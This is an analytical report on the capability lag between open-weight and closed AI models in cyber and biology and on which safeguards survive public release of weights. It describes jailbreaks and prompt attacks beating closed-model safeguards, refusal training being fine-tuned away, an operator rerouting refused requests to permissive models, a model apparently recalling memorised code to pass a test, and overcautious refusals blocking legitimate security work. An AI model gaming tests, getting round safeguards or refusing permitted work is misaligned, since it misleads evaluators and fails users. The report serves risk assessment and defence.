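Open-weight models are further behind on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated attack. A long attack requires a model to follow a plan over many steps and recover from its mistakes, and AISI couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because they lost track of the plan. AISI also had fewer cyber ranges than short tasks, so it treats the longer lag as weaker evidence. Finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills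 too. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at confirming that flaws were real (84.5% against 83.8% on a test called CyberGym) but far behind at turning them into attacks.

Public benchmarks make open-weight models look closer to the closed frontier than they are. The questions are on the internet, so they may end up in a model's training data, and developers can also tune models to do well on them. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched closed models from two months earlier. CAISI included some private tests and found a gap of eight months. On a well-known public set of programming problems, V4 Pro solved 74% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On CAISI's private test, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

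Models can also pass a test of discovery by recalling the answer. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models do this too, so it distorts estimates of the lag only if it helps one group more than the other. In separate tests that required carrying out whole attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

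Weak test set-ups make the lag look longer than it is. AISI didn't tune its tools or prompts for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics. Researchers with private benchmarks often run open-weight models through outside hosting firms to keep the questions from the developer, and a firm's faulty set-up can make a model perform worse without anyone noticing. *How far behind are open models?* gives this as a reason to doubt its own figure of eight to ten months. Closed models may also have had an advantage on some of the private tests, since OpenAI has access to most of the problems in one mathematics benchmark it paid for.

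A model's performance also depends on its budget. In Lyptus's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex went from completing 3-hour attacks to 10-hour ones when it could generate five times as much text. Most comparisons give every model the same amount of text, but open-weight models are cheaper to run. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6 and would cost an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro at DeepSeek's prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts won't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

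These comparisons all leave out closed models that outsiders can't test. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models, so open-weight models are probably further behind the laboratories' internal models than the comparisons show. The frontier can jump when such a model is released. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks.

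The private tests are the better guide to general capability because developers can't prepare their models for them. On those tests, the lag looks closer to eight months than four. The cyber lag is harder to estimate because it can change quickly when a developer concentrates on cyber capability. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the institutes' test, and GLM-5.3 scored 54% in Z.ai's own. Z.ai built both on the same base model and says the improvement came from further training on longer and more varied tasks.

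### How open-weight developers keep up

Matching an existing capability is easier than developing it first, because a developer who sees a closed model do something new knows that it is possible, and often knows roughly how it was done. Published methods also help other developers, including those that build closed models, who could learn from DeepSeek's public paper on how it trained R1.

Moonshot appears to have nearly matched GPT-5 with much less computing power. Its Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, against 150.0 for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, roughly 11 times as many. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if it were several times too high, Moonshot would still have used much less computing power.

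Distillation, or training on a closed model's outputs, is the most disputed explanation. It saves the developer much of the trial and error that went into the closed model. It works better if the developer can also see the closed model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, because the new model can then learn the steps as well as the result.

Tom's Hardware says many people believe Chinese laboratories made their great leaps through distillation, but adds that several of the leading ones deny it. Anthropic has treated distillation as an attack on its models and set out stronger defences against it in October 2026. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because the evidence is in the closed companies' account records and the open-weight developers' training data, which are private.

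Test results offer only hints. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trailed by so much on exploits. One possible reason is that closed models refuse many exploit requests from ordinary customers, which leaves less exploit work to copy. But GLM-5.3 improved most on exploits. If Z.ai's account of its training is right, a developer with a good enough base model can build the skill on its own.

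How much distillation helps open-weight models affects how to divide the risk they share with closed models. If it helps little, closed companies would only somewhat delay open-weight models by making distillation impossible.

### Could the lag grow to nine months?

In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the closed frontier. By November, Tom's Hardware thought the lag for Chinese models could reach nine months, for two reasons. The first is a shortage of computing power. Chinese companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, but the American limits behind Z.ai's reported delays have made that harder. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which are much weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations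 a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion when running a model.

The other reason is that distillation is getting harder. Besides Anthropic's new defences, closed developers now obscure their models' chains of thought, which is reportedly affecting DeepSeek. The nine-month estimate assumes that harder distillation will slow Chinese developers further.

Some evidence suggests the gap is already widening. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 18 points in November (65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro), up from 9 points in June. But Artificial Analysis changed its tests between those dates, and the new ones disadvantage Chinese models somewhat, so part of the increase comes from the change in tests. *How far behind are open models?* also found that the lag had grown since R1 came out in January 2025. AISI found that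 the lag in hacking had shrunk, but it finished those tests before the latest American rules and the new defences could have had much effect.

The nine-month figure is a journalist's estimate of the lag for Chinese models, with no published method. American companies can also publish weights, as Amazon did with Ergo, and export controls don't stop them from buying chips. A small model from the American company Thinking Machines scored the same in November as a comparable one from Alibaba. If American developers start to publish stronger models, the open-weight lag could shrink while the Chinese lag grows.

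### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they would match those two models between August and November. GLM-5.3's exploit results in August fit the early end of that range.

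A delay doesn't reduce harm by itself. If nobody does anything with the time, the same attacks happen a few months later. To prevent them, several steps have to fit inside the window:

1. The developer discovers what its model can do and tells those who need to know.
2. Defenders get access to the model, or at least to its findings.
3. They find the weaknesses that an attacker with a similar model would find.
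4. Somebody repairs them.
5. The people who run the affected systems install the repairs.

Suppose the lag is five months, defenders wait one month for access, and finding and repairing the flaws takes two more. Users then have two months to install the updates. That is enough for a web browser that updates itself, but a hospital may not be able to replace the software on a scanner in that time, and a factory may run machines whose maker no longer exists. They would need a window several times longer, or protection that doesn't depend on repairing each flaw, such as keeping the machine off the internet. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to get basic security in order and to use AI in their defences, and AISI repeats that advice because the window is short.

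Defenders benefit from the lag between closed and open-weight models only once they have access to the closed model. Time that a model spends inside a laboratory lengthens the lag but doesn't help a power company that has never heard of the model. Anthropic gave Mythos only to vetted organisations, which kept it from most attackers but also from most defenders. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have such tools too.

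An open-weight developer can extend the lag a little by holding back a model's weights, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. Z.ai also announced a programme to check selected open-source projects for flaws and to give defenders access to the model. Two weeks is long enough to repair some urgent flaws but far too short for most users to install the repairs.

Planners want to know when open-weight models will match today's best closed model, but researchers can only measure how long past gaps lasted. AISI warned that its figure was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of April. For hacking, it is safer to plan around the short end of the range, because an organisation that plans for eight months and gets four will be caught halfway through its repairs, whereas one that overestimates the urgency will only have hurried. For biology, defenders don't yet have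 a range, and several defences, such as laws that require companies to screen DNA orders, take longer to put in place than any lag in the table.

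## What do safeguards achieve on closed models, and what survives once weights are public?

Once a model's weights are public, only the safeguards built into the model itself still apply. The most common of these, training the model to refuse harmful requests, is easy to undo. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has a longer-lasting effect, and it looks more promising for biology than for hacking.

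### Which safeguards need control of access

| Safeguard | What it does | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Keeps the model from learning dangerous material | Remains, but a user can try to teach the material back |
| Refusal training | Makes the model decline harmful requests | Remains until somebody trains it away |
| Tamper-resistant training | Makes the model's protections harder to train away | Remains, for an uncertain amount of retraining |
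| Classifiers | Block harmful exchanges that the model itself would allow | Gone, unless whoever runs the copy adds some |
| Monitoring and bans | Spot misuse across many exchanges and shut out the user | Gone |
| Identity checks and tiered access | Give risky abilities only to vetted people | Gone |
| Updates and withdrawal | Repair or remove a faulty model for everyone | Gone; each user decides whether to install a new version |

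Classifiers, monitoring, identity checks and updates work only when users reach the model through a server that someone else controls. Developers can also publish classifiers for others to run, as the French company Mistral did in summer 2026 with Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, The Next Web reported. A school that runs an open-weight model could use Shieldstral to protect its pupils. But Shieldstral can't restrain the person who runs the model, because that person decides whether to switch it on.

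Identity checks also let a developer help a program's owner find flaws in it while refusing to help an intruder. Their requests look much the same, so a model that judges only the text has to help both or refuse both. In practice, closed developers often fail to make this distinction, as when their guardrails blocked Hugging Face's investigators in July 2026.

### How often the models refuse

CAISI compared the refusals of GLM-5.2 with those of American closed models. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without Z.ai's filters, and tested the American models as the public gets them, with their classifiers on. The results therefore compare a downloaded model with hosted services, and GLM-5.2 might refuse more on Z.ai's own service.

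In its cyber tests, CAISI first sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known prompt attacks, which often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, over as many as 300 steps, and it never refused. Its safeguards seem to respond more to openly malicious wording than to what the work would make possible, and few competent attackers would announce their purpose.

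In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. The graders checked whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 was therefore more willing to help than the American models, but the test didn't measure how useful its help would have been.

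The non-profit SaferAI found a starker difference. According to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. The GLM-5.2 result seems to conflict with the 30 requests that the model mostly refused. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI's tasks resembled the exploit tasks, with no stated bad intent. A model that refuses as consistently as Opus 4.7 did will probably also refuse a good deal of legitimate security work.

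Other open-weight models also help with exploits, as GLM-5.2 does. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. OpenAI's gpt-oss never refused in the company's own hacking tests in 2025, and the closed o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. The strict refusals of Opus 4.7 may mean that closed models began refusing more as they became better at hacking.

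CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested only prompts, not a copy with the refusals removed. Better refusals in an open-weight model would still deter people who lack the skill or patience to find a modified version, but would do very little to stop an organised group.

Some model-level protections survive the release of weights because the user wants to keep them. One example is resistance to instructions that outsiders plant in the emails and documents an AI agent reads. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded, although the American closed models held out longer against attacks that an automated system kept improving. A company that runs GLM-5.2 has no reason to remove this protection, since it would be the victim of such an attack.

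### What monitoring and bans add

Prompt attacks get past the safeguards on closed models too. The Next Web reported that the non-profit Far.ai had found hundreds of broadly effective ones for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such attacks remove much of the advantage that closed models get from refusals and filters. But the developer of a closed model can still fix a weakness for every user once somebody reports it, and can keep monitoring use after the filters have failed.

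Monitoring works best against long projects. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer notices one harmful session in 50. Someone who needs a single answer has a 98% chance of going unnoticed, but someone whose project takes 100 sessions has only about a 13% chance (0.98^100). This assumes that each session has an independent chance of being detected. If the monitoring can't detect a whole type of request, an attacker making only that type of request is no more likely to be noticed over 100 sessions than in one.

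A ban then interrupts the work, and the records can help investigators, as with the accounts that Anthropic banned and reported. A ban does little to set the attacker back if identity checks are weak enough that they can sign up again the same afternoon. It also can't take back answers the user already has. These safeguards depend on the company looking for misuse and acting on what it finds, which some closed developers will do better than others.

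### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company acted as attackers to find out how dangerous they could make the model. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about how a retrained copy would behave. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, its own training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

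OpenAI trained the larger of its two gpt-oss models to stop refusing. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, with no loss on tests of general ability. OpenAI then used its most effective in-house methods to train further versions to be as good as possible at biology or at hacking. It compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and its own closed model, o3.

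Testing only the released version of a model can miss what it can do after retraining. On one biology test, made up of long written questions about the stages of a biological attack, human experts score about 20%. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release scored 0 because it refused to answer, but the retrained version beat the experts. The retrained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

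The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that published papers leave out, but lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but on most tests at least one other open-weight model already scored close to the released version of gpt-oss.

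Retraining did little to improve hacking ability. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. No model broke into any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, ignoring hints, and giving up on approaches that were working, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would probably attract attention long before the last one.

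OpenAI counted these results in favour of release. It had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats, and the retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on most tests. The comparison was fairly generous by then, because o3 was no longer the most capable closed model. In July 2025 OpenAI had begun to treat a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

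Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so their tests probably overstate how much gpt-oss added to what people could already download. But their training data was small and patchy and their tools were simple, so a patient attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the biology tests use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. OpenAI was also testing a product it wanted to release, although it brought in outside experts.

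Open-weight models have become much stronger since. A year after OpenAI's models all failed on simulated networks, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on such a network in a tenth of its attempts. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, according to a table in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The leading American models averaged a similar 76% in the July government tests, though the set-ups may differ.

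The reassuring result for gpt-oss therefore can't replace a test of a 2026 model. Retraining for hacking may also work better now. It failed in 2025 mostly because the model handled long tasks badly, and newer models handle them better. OpenAI's method is still right for an open release because it tests the model an attacker would end up using.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals last through tamper-resistant training, in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the fine-tuning fails. Ideally, undoing the protection would take as much computing power as building another model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that their version withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps or more.

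*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that fairly small changes to the test could defeat protections that had looked durable. Attackers have an advantage because the developer must anticipate how people might retrain the model and then publish a fixed set of weights. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and can study those weights in private and try as often as the budget allows.

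### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

Data filtering avoids part of this problem, because an attacker can't uncover knowledge that a model never learnt. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested how well this works for biology. They used a multi-stage filter to remove text bearing on biological threats, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats to see whether an attacker could restore the knowledge.

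The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words), roughly the length of 2,000 books. Protections added after training failed at least ten times sooner. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. These results are the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive the release of a model's weights, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models tested. Larger models may be better at inferring what the filter removed by using related material that it left in.

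Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the request or by a search tool, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their models. This is a serious weakness, because models now often work with a web browser. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of their gains in biology to the model no longer refusing requests and to its use of a browser. Filtering helps most with knowledge that is hard to find online, or that an amateur wouldn't know to look for.

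OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biological text from the training data and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had been trained on the full datasets. With refusals trained out of both, the two models did about equally well on biology. But halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing it, because if a fact appears in a thousand documents, a model trained on 500 of them will probably still learn it.

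### Moonshot's filter for hacking skills

Moonshot tried data filtering at a far larger scale than O'Brien and colleagues, on Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company's Kimi website describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more training across hundreds of fields. During that training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the final stage of training. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

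Moonshot then compared the filtered model with a similar version that had kept the security data. For each task, the models got the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one 81.0%. Moonshot designed the test and hasn't published it, and nobody had independently checked the results when The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported them in October.

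The effect may be even smaller than it looks. IT之家 lists two more scores on what appears to be the same test, 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 57.1% for GLM-5.3. All four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks, with 17, 19, 18 and 12 solved. If the test is that short, the model solved two fewer tasks with the filter, which could easily be chance. A test of 42 or 63 tasks would also fit the percentages and would make the result somewhat firmer. In either case, the filtered model beat its predecessor but scored below DeepSeek's model.

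Moonshot set a relative goal. It said it didn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Maier also reports the company's claim that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under such a rule, the permitted level of danger rises with every closed release. The rule would delay the spread of new hacking skills by a few months but would not permanently block any of them.

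### Why biology is easier to filter

Much of the help an amateur would need for a biological attack is specific facts about organisms and procedures. These facts are concentrated in a specialised literature, so a filter can find a large part of them in the training data. A model can't easily deduce the result of an experiment it has never read about. Most people never need this material. Filtering makes models less useful to researchers who study dangerous pathogens for good reasons, but they could get a model trained with the material through vetted access.

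Hacking depends far more on general skill. A model that can read a large program, follow what happens to its data and notice a mistake already has most of what it needs to exploit that mistake. Moonshot couldn't remove those abilities without ruining the model for programming, one of the main things customers want it for. The model can also regain lost hacking skills through practice, because it can find out within seconds whether an exploit works. Biology experiments need a laboratory and may take days.

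The evidence for this contrast is only suggestive. The biology experiment measured the knowledge of small models, while Moonshot measured whether a very large one could complete a task. Nobody has shown that a filtered model of frontier size would fail to help a novice in a laboratory. Still, the reasons for expecting a difference are good enough that a developer who plans to publish weights should filter biological data, but shouldn't count on filtering to keep a strong programming model from being good at hacking.

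### Who checks a model before release

Developers can't recall weights once they publish them, so they have to do their checking before release. How they do this varies a great deal, even between two models from the same company.

| Open-weight model | Time between launch and publication of weights | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | None | OpenAI retrained it for harm before release |
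| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | None | CAISI published its tests after release |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | About 11 days | The British and American institutes tested its hacking before the weights were out |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | About two weeks | Z.ai's own tests, and evaluation by vetted security partners |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | About 12 days | Moonshot's comparison with an unfiltered version |

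Z.ai changed its safety practice within one summer. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, but it delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and used that time to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, and said this would benefit defenders. The precaution therefore addressed a danger that Z.ai had chosen to create. Z.ai could still have withheld the weights during the delay, but it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release.

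Government testing only loosely follows the distinction between closed and open-weight models. In summer 2026 the White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, which reportedly left out open ones (The Next Web). That would exclude the releases for which a mistake is hardest to correct. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be looking for ways to regulate open models. Any American review would have limited influence over a Chinese company that publishes its weights worldwide.

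Government scientists have nonetheless tested open-weight models. A report that comes out after the weights are public, as with GLM-5.2, can warn defenders but can't stop the release. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 earlier, while Moonshot still held the weights, but they covered only cyber capabilities. TechInformed noted that their overall estimate rested on one benchmark, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which evaluations they could run. Moonshot published the weights on schedule.

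Chinese AI rules have focused more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford University (cited in The Next Web). In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that find software flaws (The Indian Express). If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, they could apply to models such as GLM-5.3, whose developer advertises its ability to find such flaws.

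## Which kind of model adds more to the risk of biological attack?

Open-weight models probably add more to the danger from amateurs, because nobody can cut off a person who is using a downloaded copy. Closed models may add more to the danger from trained scientists, because they are more capable and their filters allow much of the research that could serve either medicine or a weapon. The evidence for both judgements is thin, and the best laboratory trial so far used closed models from mid-2025.

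### What an attacker would have to do

Anyone who wants to obtain, produce and release a pathogen needs much more than information. In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the American research institute RAND, says that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long path, with technical, operational and motivational barriers all along it.

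A model helps most when the obstacle is knowledge. It can pull together scattered papers, explain a method in plain language and suggest why an experiment failed, but it can't supply regulated materials or do the physical lab work. Even correct instructions aren't always enough. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale warns that putting genetic material into cells doesn't automatically produce a virus. Experienced researchers know how to work out what went wrong and what to change, a skill that is hard to learn from a textbook.

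### Models beat virologists on written tests

The non-profit SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure this troubleshooting skill. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of its 322 questions, according to Hindustan Times. By May 2026 the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of experts in 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported.

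A model's high score doesn't show that an untrained person could get the same answers from it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 biology novices. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered written questions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and worked on longer computer-based problems. Participants with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

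The models often did better alone than with a novice. Assisted novices scored only 28% on the virology test, so they probably got much less out of the models than they could have. Uplift, the improvement over what people can do with other tools, could therefore grow as users gain practice, even if the models stay the same.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do biology in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants got safety training but no lessons in technique. They had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that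 included irrelevant ones.

The tasks simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Three of the five tasks were considered core: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group with the internet alone, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet-only group had got that far.

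Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly hindering people, having no effect, or more than doubling their chance of success. Biologists and experienced forecasters had expected a much larger effect, predicting on average that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks.

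### Why the trial doesn't settle the matter for 2026

The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. Active Site, the non-profit that ran it, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Their pooled analysis put the upper limit for the core tasks at 2.35 times the internet group's success rate. At that limit, roughly 15 novices in 100 would finish instead of six or seven, which would matter a great deal if many people were trying.

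The novices may have failed partly because the models gave them wrong advice, and not only because they lacked hands-on skill, so a better model could help them more. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND read the transcripts and found that the models' advice was often wrong, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The errors were especially common in the DNA task, where the models proposed wrong sequences and materials. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. Hands-on skill was also easier to pick up than the organisers expected, at least for growing cells, which more than half of the internet group managed. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

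Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst a frontier model could do. Their participants started with o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only in the later weeks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

In some ways, success was easier in the trial than it would be for an attacker. The organisers provided a working, stocked laboratory and divided the project into separate tasks. An attacker would have to arrange all of this without attracting attention.

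The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so in that respect they were more like downloaded models than the products customers buy. If the general lag of four to eight months holds for biology, open-weight models reached the same level by about early 2026. The trial is therefore a rough guide to how much help a novice could have got from an open-weight model at that time, although it tested none.

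### What developers concluded about their closed models

Developers have had to decide on safeguards without waiting for better trials. Their published conclusions have become less reassuring since 2025:

| Date | Model | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Could not rule out that it had reached the threshold for stronger safeguards |
| 2025 | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking (OpenAI) | Treated as "High" capability, as a precaution |
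| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Reached an early-warning level for chemical and biological risk |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Could not confidently rule out help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's current models | Could no longer give an assurance that they fall well short of helping sophisticated users |

The 2025 decisions mainly concerned novices who might recreate a known weapon, while Anthropic's 2026 statements concern people who already have training and laboratories. So Anthropic could put Opus 4 under stronger safeguards in 2025 and still say later that the model had been well below the level needed to help an expert.

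None of these findings shows that a model can enable someone to acquire a working weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2025 that they lacked definitive evidence of this. Anthropic did have some evidence from its own trials, in which novices using Claude did notably better at tasks related to acquiring a weapon. Zhang and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision on Opus 4.

The closed models' safeguards weren't very effective at first. In the same study of novices, which used models from 2025, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information. Developers have since tightened their controls. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now vet users who want advanced capabilities and monitor account activity.

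### What open-weight models can do in biology

Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models in 2026 and found their biological capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap. The similarity in capabilities fits earlier results described in James Zhang's 2026 master's thesis at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. On the tacit-knowledge test OpenAI used for gpt-oss, the best open-weight and closed models came within five percentage points of the company's estimate for human experts.

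The closed developers' doubts therefore apply to open-weight models too. If Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't rule out that their 2025 models without safeguards would help novices, it is hard to see how anyone could rule it out for the open-weight models of late 2026. The closed companies responded by adding classifiers and account checks, which a downloaded copy of an open-weight model lacks. Filtering the training data could keep some biological knowledge out of future models, but it wouldn't change the models people already have.

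A model's willingness to answer is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. CBS News reported that the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to offer a plan for a biological attack, but this doesn't show that the plan was sound. Participants in the laboratory trial got many confident answers that were wrong.

People can also download AI tools that are smaller and more specialised than language models, which biologists use to design proteins and analyse genomes. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A general-purpose model can operate such a tool for someone who wouldn't know how to, so a closed model and an open tool can be more dangerous together than either is alone.

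### What Anthropic found on its own service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. All the users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm. The company believes it is the first to publish evidence of this kind from its own platform.

One case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed project, at a military research institute, aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. It banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and changed the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to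 more permissive models.

The safeguards did limit some of the help. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but classifiers blocked the work on stronger models, leaving only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two models gave mainly clerical help. In another case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases, which concerned venoms and toxins, went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons.

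These scientists could have downloaded an open-weight model without hiding from anyone. Some of them, or the resellers who served them, instead went to a lot of trouble to reach Claude, which suggests that it offered something the free alternatives didn't, perhaps better scientific ability or just convenience. Closed models were helping skilled people with ambiguous research, and their developers found it hard to separate the harmful work from the rest. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer frontier biology is through programmes for trusted users.

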